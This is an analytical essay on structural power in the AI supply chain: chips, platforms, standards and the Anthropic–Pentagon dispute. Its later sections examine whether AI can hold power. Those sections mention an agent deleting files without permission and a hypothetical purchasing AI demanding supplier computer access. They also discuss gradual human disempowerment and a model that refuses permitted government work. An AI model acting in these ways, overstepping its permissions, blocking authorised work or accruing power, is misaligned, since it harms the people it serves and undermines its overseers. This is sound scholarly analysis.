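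A government's demand for control is weak evidence that it has power, because it may be making the demand because it has lost control. Bosoer notes that the United States is one of the few governments that don't make this demand, since most of the companies are American. Her conclusion fits the United States and China well, which together decided how many H200s Chinese companies could use. It fits Malaysia or Brazil less well, because neither had a comparable say over American rules that now apply to data centres on its territory. This is the upward movement of power that Strange described, so the export controls don't refute Strange as clearly as they first appear to.

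Common Wealth's *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026) describes the American government and the largest technology companies as a coalition of "frenemies", rather than treating control as a choice between firms and states. They support each other against the rest of the world while competing for the upper hand. In June 2026 Trump threatened tariffs of 100% if the European Union agreed on a common digital tax. The government also takes 25% of H200 sales and holds a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel. The companies carry out the government's policy abroad. When the United States imposed sanctions on the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, Microsoft suspended his email account, although the company says it never cut off the court itself.

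Common Wealth thinks the companies are the stronger partner, because the government depends on their cloud services and they hardly need its money. Microsoft's active defence contracts in the 2025 financial year had a total value of about $1.5 billion, or about half a percent of its annual revenue. But Washington also decides which countries the companies can sell to, protects them from foreign regulators and can sue to break them up. Nvidia gets most of its revenue from private customers, but this did not save its business in China.

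Another problem with the coalition theory is that it fits both cooperation and conflict. Testing it would require stating in advance which disputes the companies should win if it is correct.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, and the negotiations failed. On 3 March 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, used two laws to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using it in Pentagon work.

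Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one of the designations was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how both rulings can stand. The California judge held that the law before her court required a hostile motive, and she found none. The majority in Washington held that the other law requires only a reasonable judgement that a supplier poses a risk. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation as a breach of its terms of use. According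 to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would alter Claude to block work the contract allowed. The dissenting judge believed that this law also required malicious intent.

In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

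The start of this dispute fits Strange's account of structural power. A private company had set rules for how its own country's armed forces could use its product, and the forces had to accept them or do without it. The Pentagon was able to give up the product because it had also signed contracts of up to the same value with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Google and xAI in July. Making AI models is also the least concentrated stage in Akimitsu's supply chain when concentration is measured by firm.

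The dispute therefore supports Bosoer's view in cases where a government has other suppliers, but it is a poor test of Common Wealth's claim, which is mainly about the cloud. If Amazon objected to a military operation, the Air Force could not move its satellite control system to another company by the end of the month.

The effect on other companies may matter more than the lost contract. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. If so, an AI company that hopes to sell to the military will hesitate to set conditions, even if nobody threatens it. The government would then have structural power over such companies. The Pentagon's concern is that a supplier's model might refuse to work during an operation and cost lives. Both can be right,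 since each side was trying to set the terms on which the other had to act.

The government's victory was also limited. The exclusion covers only Pentagon work, not the rest of the government or private customers, and a court struck down half of its legal basis.

### Is compute a fifth structure?

Ereli proposes that compute is a fifth structure alongside Strange's four, "or, more precisely", the material on which those four increasingly depend. These are separate claims, and the second is more ambitious and harder to defend. Strange rejected theories that put one source of power beneath all the others, and the Federal Reserve did not need AI accelerators to lend dollars to Europe in 2008.

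The case for treating compute as one structure among five is stronger. A company can use computing power on another continent without owning or importing anything, so the rules for goods did not clearly cover it and BIS had to write a new rule. In this respect, compute resembles credit. Whoever rations it has a say in which projects go ahead, and those who get it can do things that others can't.

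Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, gives Ereli limited support by separating infrastructure from finance, technical capability and productivity. In his account, finance pays for infrastructure, which affects what AI systems can do and so makes productivity gains possible. He calls something infrastructure when others organise their work around it, need it to take part and can't easily replace it. Compute meets this test, but so would railways and electricity grids. Herrera also uses Strange's theory to interpret his own four stages and doesn't propose changing her theory.

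Compute seems to me to belong to Strange's production structure, whose description easily fits lithography machines, chip factories and data centres. It also differs from credit in an important way, because a bank can create credit on its own books, but somebody has to manufacture compute. This is why ASML and TSMC matter so much.

Compute also looks similar to energy, which almost every industry needs and which Strange counted among her secondary structures. Governments restrict chip sales for security reasons, investors pay for the data centres, and patents and know-how protect ASML and Nvidia from competitors.

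A fifth structure would be justified if control of compute gave someone power that the existing four could not explain, but the supply chain has no clear example of this so far. Adding a fifth would also make measurement harder. Nvidia's lead in chip design already counts towards both production and knowledge, so an analyst who added up scores for all five structures could count it three times.

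## Do AI platforms and technical standards give their makers structural power?

Chipmakers can ration AI chips because demand exceeds supply. A technical standard is a shared specification that lets products work together or show that they comply with a rule. Standards and most software cost almost nothing to copy, so any structural power that the makers of standards and platforms have must come mainly from the number of people who already depend on them.

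Herrera counts control of standards and cloud platforms as structural power over AI, alongside control of finance and supply chains. To judge a particular case, one can ask who can change the rule, who must follow it, how hard it would be to leave and who benefits. The answers often involve different parties. For example, Anthropic wrote a standard that its rivals now follow, but cannot stop them from using it.

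### Why people stay with a worse standard

Suppose 100 people are divided between two standards, and a standard is worth one unit to a user for every person she can reach through it. The first has 80 users. The second has 20, but its better design adds 30 units for each user. A newcomer would get 80 units from the first and 20 + 30 = 50 from the second, so she joins the first. Yet if all 100 people used the second, each would get 100 + 30 = 130 units, more than any of them gets now.

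| Situation | Value of the first standard | Value of the second standard |
|---|---|---|
| 80 people use the first and 20 the second | 80 | 50 |
| 15 people have switched (65 and 35) | 65 | 65 |
| 16 people have switched (64 and 36) | 64 | 66 |
| All 100 use the same standard | 100 | 130 |

Once 16 people have switched, newcomers prefer the second standard and the remaining users have a reason to follow. But the first person to switch gives up about 80 units for about 50, so nobody wants to go first, a problem economists call excess inertia.

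If a company owns the first standard, it can charge a newcomer up to 30 units more than the second one costs without losing her. If all 100 users could decide together, the company would have to pay each of them 30 units to stay. Its power therefore depends on their inability to move as a group, which also protects the dollar. If nobody owns the standard, users find it just as hard to leave, but nobody can collect the 30 units. This lock-in is an impersonal effect in Guzzini's sense.

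A converter that let users of each standard reach users of the other would end the lock-in, because a newcomer would then value the first standard at 100 and the second at 130. The owner of the first standard has good reason to block such converters, and it has much more power if it can block them.

Leaving is sometimes easier than the example suggests. Most people care about reaching only a few colleagues or customers, so a small team can often switch together.

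### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a program for writing code with AI. According to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026), it first became popular because programmers could choose between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. In August 2026 Elon Musk's SpaceX, which also makes the Grok models, completed its purchase of Cursor for $60 billion. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date.

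OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explained that the company could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. After Musk bought Twitter, which is now part of SpaceX, Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI. Musk had also admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) explains that xAI had used the output of OpenAI's models to train its own, a practice called distillation. The contract with Cursor let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided, but said it would supply no new models in the meantime.

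OpenAI never carried out the cut-off. On 12 November it extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the program Grok Build. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the program now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, the model OpenAI had most wanted to protect. The agreement strengthens protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their output. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

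Cursor could probably have managed without OpenAI. Its co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI's models served about 5% of its traffic. He had an interest in making the loss sound small, and past use doesn't measure what future models would have been worth. But Anthropic had promised to keep increasing the computing power behind Claude in Cursor, and Cursor had models of its own. Its own models were a less secure fallback than they appeared, because it had built one of them, Composer 2, on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor later told two committees of the US House of Representatives that it would explore phasing out Chinese models, according to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*.

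Programmers could also get round the cut-off. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) noted that they could connect their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor, though they would have to pay OpenAI separately and could not use the connection for autocomplete or background agents. They could also install Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, inside Cursor. Either way, OpenAI would have kept the customer and Cursor would have lost its position as the intermediary.

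The threat to stop supplying Cursor was relational power. It may have worked, since SpaceX accepted new protections, but outsiders can't tell which side gave up more. OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. Clubic repeats TechCrunch's unconfirmed guesses that OpenAI wanted the revenue before listing its shares and that SpaceX would like OpenAI as a data-centre customer.

OpenAI has more structural power through its terms of service. It says it typically negotiates custom contracts with large partners such as SpaceX, whereas a start-up with two employees has to accept the standard terms. Changing suppliers wouldn't free the start-up from the ban on distillation, because other leading developers also forbid customers to use their output to train competing models. OpenAI notes that xAI's terms are similar. The large developers all benefit from this rule, and no single developer could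 remove it from the industry, though Musk's admission suggests they can't fully enforce it.

Truell complained that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". A company that sells models and competes with its customers has reasons not to be neutral. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice, because OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, another coding program. Anthropic restored access after a different company bought Windsurf. Whatever the outcome of either dispute, start-ups that build on these models now have to consider how their suppliers would react before they choose a buyer, even if no supplier has threatened them.

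### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs the best-known website for sharing open AI models. Three French entrepreneurs founded it in New York in 2016, according to the German broadcaster DW. In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy it for $12.93 billion. Nvidia said that more than 18 million people used the site to share over 3 million models, and that more than 200,000 companies used it to find, test and run AI.

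Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face is not yet complete. NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reported in October that the US Department of Justice had asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI. Such questions are routine in large mergers and may lead to nothing. In November Jensen Huang, who had announced the purchase, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026) still expected the deal to close in the first half of 2027.

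Huang had promised that Hugging Face would remain open to everyone and that developers would not need Nvidia's chips to use it. Nvidia could still influence developers while keeping this promise. It could, for instance, have new models run well on its own chips from the first day but on AMD's a month later, or list its own cloud service first when developers look for somewhere to run a model. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) names such steering as the main thing to watch. Nobody would have to choose Nvidia, but the other options would become a little less convenient, which is how Strange thought structural power worked.

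How much Nvidia could do depends on how easily developers can leave, and China offers some evidence. Since 2023, people there have been unable to reach Hugging Face directly. They download models from copies of the site or from ModelScope, a similar service run by the Chinese company Alibaba, and China has still become a leading source of open models. Yet Chinese developers continue to publish their models on Hugging Face, because most foreign users look for them there. A download site is easy to replace because its files can be copied freely, but its audience is much harder to replace, as in the example of the two standards.

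Developers who want people to find their models, and rival chipmakers whose products need to work with those models, would therefore lose the most by leaving. Someone who only wants to download a popular model could get it elsewhere within minutes. If Nvidia made the site much worse for AMD's chips, AMD and the large cloud companies could afford to set up an alternative together. Nvidia is more likely to use this power to make small changes, because no single one would justify the expense of leaving.

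Hugging Face now sets the site's rules, and Nvidia can set them only if the purchase goes through. How Nvidia treats an earlier acquisition should give some evidence of what to expect. In December 2025 it bought SchedMD, whose open-source software helps run supercomputers, and promised to keep the software open. According to NDTV, the Department of Justice has examined that purchase too.

### The Model Context Protocol

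An AI application needs a connection to each tool it uses, such as a calendar or a company's file search. If every pairing of application and tool needs its own connector, programmers have to write 1,000 connectors to link ten applications to 100 tools. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool needs only one, so 110 are enough.

Anthropic published such a protocol, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024. The maker of a tool writes a small program, called a server, that lists the tool's functions in a standard format. The AI application reads the list and sends requests in the same format. Anthropic released MCP under a licence that lets anyone use, copy or change it for free.

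Anthropic's main rivals adopted MCP within months. OpenAI announced support in March 2025, Google followed in April, and Microsoft joined the group steering the protocol in May. They could have written their own protocol, but programmers had already built many MCP servers, and a new protocol would have started with none. It also helped that Anthropic could not charge them for MCP or cut them off from it, as OpenAI had planned to do with Cursor.

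In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. Anthropic set up the fund with OpenAI and the payments company Block. By then Anthropic counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers. The foundation's board controls the budget and admits new projects, but leaves technical decisions about MCP to its maintainers, the people who review and approve changes. Under the 2025 rules, maintainers held their positions as individuals, no company had a reserved seat, and the lead maintainers could overrule the others. The lead maintainers were the two engineers who had created MCP at Anthropic.

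Anthropic gave up ownership but kept some influence through its people, who know the protocol better than anyone else and can affect which changes come first. Early decisions also matter because everyone inherits them. The first version gave servers no standard way to check who was connecting over the internet. A revision in March 2025 added one, but security specialists complained that it was awkward for companies with existing login systems, and the maintainers changed it in June. Outsiders could get the rule changed, but only by persuading the maintainers.

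The freedom to copy MCP gives users limited protection. Anyone can publish a modified version, but it will have no users at first. In the earlier example, a copy that was better by 30 units would be worth 30 to a newcomer, while the original would be worth at least 80. The freedom is more useful to companies the size of Google and Microsoft. If the maintainers favoured Anthropic too openly, a few such companies could agree on a modified version and bring most of their users with them. The maintainers presumably know this, so the large companies may have influence over MCP without ever doing so.

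MCP lets Anthropic's models use tools that people may have built with ChatGPT in mind. But every other developer gets the same benefit, and a newcomer with few users of its own perhaps gains most. MCP seems to have given Anthropic a say in how AI systems connect to tools but little power over any particular rival.

It is easier to control an application that uses the protocol than the protocol itself. OpenAI based its system for adding outside apps to ChatGPT on MCP, and it reviews apps before listing them in its directory. If OpenAI rejects a travel company's app, the company can't reach ChatGPT's users with it, even if the app follows the protocol. OpenAI therefore has more power over the travel company here than Anthropic, which wrote the standard, does.

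### European standards for the AI Act

Companies can ignore MCP if they don't need it, but official standards carry legal weight. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's credit. These systems must, for example, achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy". The Act doesn't specify what level is appropriate for ranking job applicants. It leaves much of this detail to harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the request of the European Commission.

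A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities have to assume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence to the contrary. The presumption applies only after the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's *Official Journal*. Following the standard is voluntary, but a company that complies in another way has to show that its method meets the legal requirements.

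The cost of not using harmonised standards depends on the product. Providers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance whether or not they use the standards. A provider of biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, may do this only if it fully applies the standards. Otherwise, it must pay an outside body to inspect its work.

In May 2023 the Commission asked two organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to produce standards in ten areas by April 2025. Their members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany. These bodies send experts to a joint committee to write the drafts, then vote on them. The experts are mostly volunteers whose employers pay for their time, which favours large companies.

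The committee missed its deadline by a wide margin. The first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment in October 2025. That month CEN and CENELEC shortened their procedure, letting a standard skip its final vote if the national bodies had approved it in an earlier vote. They hoped to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. At the end of 2025 the Commission had not published a reference to any of them, so no company could claim the presumption.

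The law's main high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them because the standards were not ready, and the EU has since moved them to December 2027 for most uses and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Companies that found the duties expensive gained more than a year. This doesn't prove that they slowed the drafting on purpose, since the committee had to turn legal aims such as protecting fundamental rights into technical tests, which engineers had rarely attempted.

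Most of what is known about companies' influence comes from counting committee members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the 143 members it had identified came from companies or consultancies, including Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google. These figures describe the committee's membership but don't show whose proposals ended up in the text. Comparing successive drafts with each company's comments would give better evidence, but the committee's working papers are not public.

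Companies did not get everything that would have suited them. Many had already adopted international standards on managing AI and would have saved money if the EU had accepted them. The Commission's research centre concluded in 2024 that such standards mostly dealt with risks to an organisation's own aims, whereas the AI Act protects people's health, safety and rights. The committee therefore had to write much of the European text from scratch.

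Common Wealth makes a stronger claim about the TRIPS agreement, which it says IBM, Pfizer and Microsoft drafted. Company lobbyists published a detailed proposal in 1988, and much of it resembles the final agreement. But governments negotiated the text for years and could have rejected it. Influence over a first draft matters a great deal when the people who vote on it have less time and expertise than its writers, and this is the main reason to worry about the AI standards too.

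Large companies are likely to benefit most from the European standards, since their employees learn early what the text will require. Small companies may still prefer an imperfect standard to interpreting the law themselves. The companies that help draft the standards also have to follow them if they want the presumption of conformity.

Their control is limited because the Commission decides what to ask for and can refuse to publish a reference to a standard that falls short. If the standards organisations deliver late or badly, it can write "common specifications" that give companies the same presumption. To do this well, the Commission would need its own technical experts, but many of the people who know the subject best work for the companies it is trying to regulate.

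## Can an AI system itself hold structural power?

In the disputes over chips, platforms and standards, any power was held by companies, governments and committees. People also describe AI itself as powerful, which can mean three things, each requiring different evidence. An AI system may be an instrument of its owner's structural power. Its widespread use may shape other people's choices without anyone intending it. Or it may set terms for others to pursue its own aims.

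| Claim | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| AI is its owner's instrument | The owner can change or withdraw the system, and the terms others face change with it |
| Widespread use shapes choices unintentionally | Users choose differently from similar people without the system, and so many do so that others have to adapt |
| AI sets terms for its own ends | The system keeps pursuing a goal nobody gave it, others have to act on its terms, and its owner can't easily restore the old ones |

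### An instrument of its owner

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) describes AI as a technology that shifts power among states, companies and citizens. When a government uses face recognition, for example, the government rather than the software gains power, because the government learns more about the people on its territory and can control them more easily.

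The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic fits this description because the Pentagon saw the risk as coming from Anthropic, which could alter Claude, rather than from Claude itself.

This is the easiest of the three claims to support, but it doesn't cover effects that an owner neither planned nor noticed.

### The defaults that models spread

People who ask a model to write a program often don't specify the programming language or libraries (ready-made packages of code), so the model has to choose. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025; first circulated as *LLMs Love Python*) tested what eight models choose, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

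In one study, eight models were each given 525 Python tasks and told to use an outside library, without one being named. All eight relied most on the same three libraries, and none used more than 39 in total. NumPy, the most popular, appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it. The models used pandas, a data library from 2010, in 58% of the tasks, but never used Polars, a fast-growing alternative from 2020.

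On general tasks that did not specify a programming language, the models used Python 90–97% of the time. That may be harmless, as Python is popular and easy to read, so Twist and colleagues also described five projects for which it is a poor choice, such as a trading platform that has to react very fast. They collected 100 answers per project from each model. Python was still the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. The researchers also asked the models to rank the best languages for these projects. A model's top recommendation matched the language it used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations. The defaults therefore seem to reflect patterns learned in training more than the needs of the task.

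These models are now old. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested four newer coding agents, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, on six small choices, such as whether a program should return an ID as a number or as text. In a project with no relevant examples, all four agents had the same default on all six. But the defaults were easy to override. When the existing code consistently did the opposite and the task said to follow its conventions, the agents did so in 359 of 360 trials. When a written rule contradicted the existing code, they followed the rule in 59 of 60 trials, compared with 38 of 60 when they had an example but no rule.

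A default therefore has little effect on programmers who know what they want. It matters most to a beginner who starts a new project and leaves the choice to the model. Later agents then copy the code in those first files, although Zhu and colleagues didn't test this sequence. Even then, the pattern might not spread far. Agents adopted a pattern 96% of the time when three examples were in closely related files, but only 4% of the time when the three examples were in a neighbouring part of the same project.

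*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) reports that Claude, Codex, Cursor and Copilot account for more than 80% of the adoption of coding agents. If all four shared a default, it could spread widely. That reach isn't yet evidence of power, because users might have chosen the same tools without the agents.

Makers of new libraries probably have the most at stake. If models never suggest a library, its maker loses users and may have to copy the design of an older rival or pay for publicity. Nobody would have set these terms, so in Guzzini's vocabulary this would be governance rather than power. Twist and colleagues warn of such a feedback loop but didn't measure one. They also mention early evidence that coding agents working in real projects choose more varied libraries. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions*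 (2026) describes a planned test of whether two coding tools keep picking the same library when told to use one of their choice. To show an effect on the makers, researchers would also have to compare similar projects with and without AI.

The developers' role in this may grow over time. A company that learns that its model is biased towards Python and doesn't correct it has made a choice, as the Federal Reserve did once it knew how its interest rates were affecting Mexico.

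### Similar answers for many users

Similar answers are more surprising in creative writing than in code, because creative writing has fewer conventions that make sameness useful. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked each of 25 models 50 times for a metaphor about time. They reported that the answers formed two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

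Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the experiment with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI and added eleven other topics. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers about time, but the weaver appeared in only 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. Many rarer images made up the rest, and some answers offered several metaphors. Answers about time were among the least varied of the twelve topics, so they make the problem look worse than it usually is.

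Their more serious objection is that Jiang and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. People have likened time to a river for centuries, and a thousand people given the same request might well do the same. The similarity score is also hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues treated a score above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20–32% of pairs of answers with different ideas to the same prompt also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some similarity remains unexplained. Changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied.

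Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real. If it is, researchers would still need to show how it affects people. A poet can ignore the river metaphor and ask for something else. A job applicant has less freedom if every employer screens applications with models that prefer the same style, because that shared preference can rule the applicant out of many jobs at once. Neither study tested a case like this.

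### Aims of its own

An AI system can set terms for its own ends only if it has ends. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, counts a system as having a goal if it reliably acts as though it did, without addressing what goes on inside it. The paper cites several experiments in which systems acted on goals their developers hadn't intended.

Those experiments meet only part of the standard. An agent that deletes a file without permission has acted against someone's wishes and may have done serious harm, but the owner can restore the file and everyone else carries on under the old rules. Structural power would need a more lasting effect. Suppose an AI system that runs a large company's purchasing began, without being asked, to favour suppliers who gave it access to their own computers. If suppliers came to accept this as a condition of doing business,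 and the company couldn't stop it without halting its purchases, the system would have set terms for others. No case of this kind is well documented.

If an AI system itself seemed to hold structural power, investigators would have to rule out the simpler explanation that a company was using it as an instrument. A company is doing this if it could stop the system's practice but likes the result, whatever the system's original goal was.

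### A fourth actor in society?

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, think it is unnecessary to look for aims in an AI system. They propose counting some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They argue that courts and officials came to treat companies as actors because it was practical, not because anyone believed companies had minds.

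A system passes their test if others have to arrange their behaviour around it, have to treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and can't easily bypass or override it. An automated fraud check that freezes a customer's bank account passes. A market fails because it has no clear boundary and no output that can be traced back to it. Actors that pass can hold five kinds of power: economic power, power over what counts as fact, power over how people interpret facts, authority that rests on consent, and physical force.

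The test's result depends heavily on who applies it. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to grade students whose exams the pandemic had cancelled. The algorithm was an actor for students, who couldn't bypass it, but not for the government, which dropped it after a public outcry and went back to teachers' assessments. For drivers, a traffic light would also pass the test. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues exclude such devices by also requiring qualities such as learning from huge numbers of people and working in ways that even the designers can't fully explain. These qualities make a system harder to supervise, but they don't show that it has power independent of its owner.

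Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues concede much of this when they call AI's legitimacy "entirely derivative", because it comes from the people and institutions that design, deploy and rely on the systems. Their proposal also excludes markets, which limits what it can explain. If many competing models steer programmers towards NumPy, the result resembles a market outcome because no single system causes it.

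For now, the view that power belongs to those who train, own and deploy AI fits the evidence better. The proposal is most useful as a warning about systems that have become very hard to remove. Once an office has dismissed the staff who made a decision and rebuilt its procedures around the software, the manager may still own the system but be unable to manage without it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests a good test for such cases, which is whether the organisation could take the work back in practice, not whether it has kept the right to do so. Trained staff and a tested fallback system would be evidence that it could.

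### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, fear that whole societies could end up in that manager's position without any AI system seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that institutions serve people partly because people steer them openly, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on human work, which Kulveit and colleagues think may matter more. For over a century, around 60% of American national output has gone to pay for labour, and this is how most people get money to spend. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they have reason to educate them and to avoid enraging them.

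If AI does people's work more cheaply, companies and states that keep people in their jobs will fall behind those that don't. Wages will shrink, and so will consumers' influence. A government that relies on taxes from AI companies has less reason to care what voters want. Losing influence in one area can also weaken people in others, because companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying against laws that would protect those workers. In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable but lose their influence, while in the worst they can't afford land, energy or food.

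Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to "rentier states", which rely mainly on income such as oil revenue and can therefore ignore their citizens. The comparison is helpful, but oil wealth doesn't always have this effect. Norway became rich from oil and stayed a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before the money arrived.

Mohseni turns the point about dependence into a bargaining model in which people and an AI system with its own goals divide the world's resources. Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands, so that people need only a quarter of them to live as well as before. Suppose also that the AI, with all the resources but no human help, could produce 60% of what it produces with help. It then gains from any deal that leaves it more than 60% of the resources, so it can offer people up to 40%, well above the quarter they need.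 If it could produce 90% alone, it would offer less than 10%, and people would be worse off than before AI. An AI that needed no help would leave people their quarter only if they could cut its output by more than a quarter by refusing to cooperate, or if it cared about them.

In this part of the model, the AI's capability makes no difference as long as its dependence on people stays the same. Mohseni assumes but doesn't prove that greater capability reduces that dependence.

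The main objection is that the power would pass to other people, not to AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay its author calls very rough, points out that when wages disappear, income goes to the owners of the machines, who are human. Most people might lose their influence, but the heads of governments and AI companies would keep theirs, and AI systems would warn them if they were about to lose it. The author guesses that extreme concentration of power, or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't reliably do what people intend, is ten times more likely than a future in which everyone loses power even though AI reliably does what they intend.

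That number is only a guess, but the objection seems right about who would gain first. Mohseni's model allows for this, since he says that if AI remains a tool, the other party to the bargain is whoever controls it. Someone with no job and no shares would be in much the same position either way. The law could also help humans keep ownership. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes creating legal entities for AI agents, with humans owning the entities. It says these entities might come to control much of the economy, but predicts that owners would resist if an agent used an entity's assets for its own ends.

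Ownership may protect people less than the objection assumes. An owner who relied on AI for every decision and could no longer follow the reasons for them might have as little say as a small shareholder, despite having a much larger fortune.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He argues that their feedback loops only make matters worse, whereas in past technological upheavals people organised, fought back and changed the outcome. He expects major conflict over AI, and thinks that anticipation of the most advanced systems may be enough to start it before they exist. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but mostly to explain why it might fail.

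Jedlička is probably right that the path would be less smooth, though conflict doesn't guarantee that workers or voters win. According to the essay on concentration, a gradual problem also leaves time to respond. But people would have to respond early enough, because a strike by tax officials or lorry drivers hurts a government only while it still needs their work.

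## What do option-counting measures of an agent's power calculate?

An option-counting measure scores an agent by the range of outcomes or goals it could reach, whereas profit shares and network centrality describe what a party owns and where it stands among others. Economists and computer scientists developed option-counting measures for purposes other than studying the world economy, such as comparing how much freedom of choice people have or giving robots a general motive. These measures don't depend on an agent's actual goal, so they are useful when nobody knows what the agent will want.

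### Counting the options in a set

The plainest measure is the number of options an agent can choose from. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that anyone who accepts three plausible axioms has to use it. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, gives their names:

- Indifference between no-choice situations: any two sets with only one option offer the same freedom.
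- Strict monotonicity: two different options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Independence: adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they rank against each other.

Suppose a company can buy cloud services from Amazon, Microsoft or Alibaba. The first axiom implies that having only Microsoft offers as much freedom as having only Alibaba. Adding Amazon to both sets must preserve the tie, so Microsoft and Amazon offer as much freedom as Alibaba and Amazon. Repeating this step shows that all sets of the same size offer equal freedom. Strict monotonicity implies that Amazon and Microsoft offer more freedom than Amazon alone. Adding Alibaba to both sets then shows that three options offer more freedom than two, and the same reasoning works for larger sets.

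The example also shows a flaw in counting. A company that fears American sanctions gains little from a second American supplier and a lot from a Chinese one, but the independence axiom prevents the ranking from reflecting this difference. Counting also ignores how good the options are. By the first axiom, a borrower whose only offer is a fair loan is as free as one whose only offer is a ruinous loan. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call the counting principle "naive". Klemisch-Ahlert compares it with a ranking based on the range that the options span, and with rules for cases where number and range give different rankings. Using range requires a measure of how far apart two options are.

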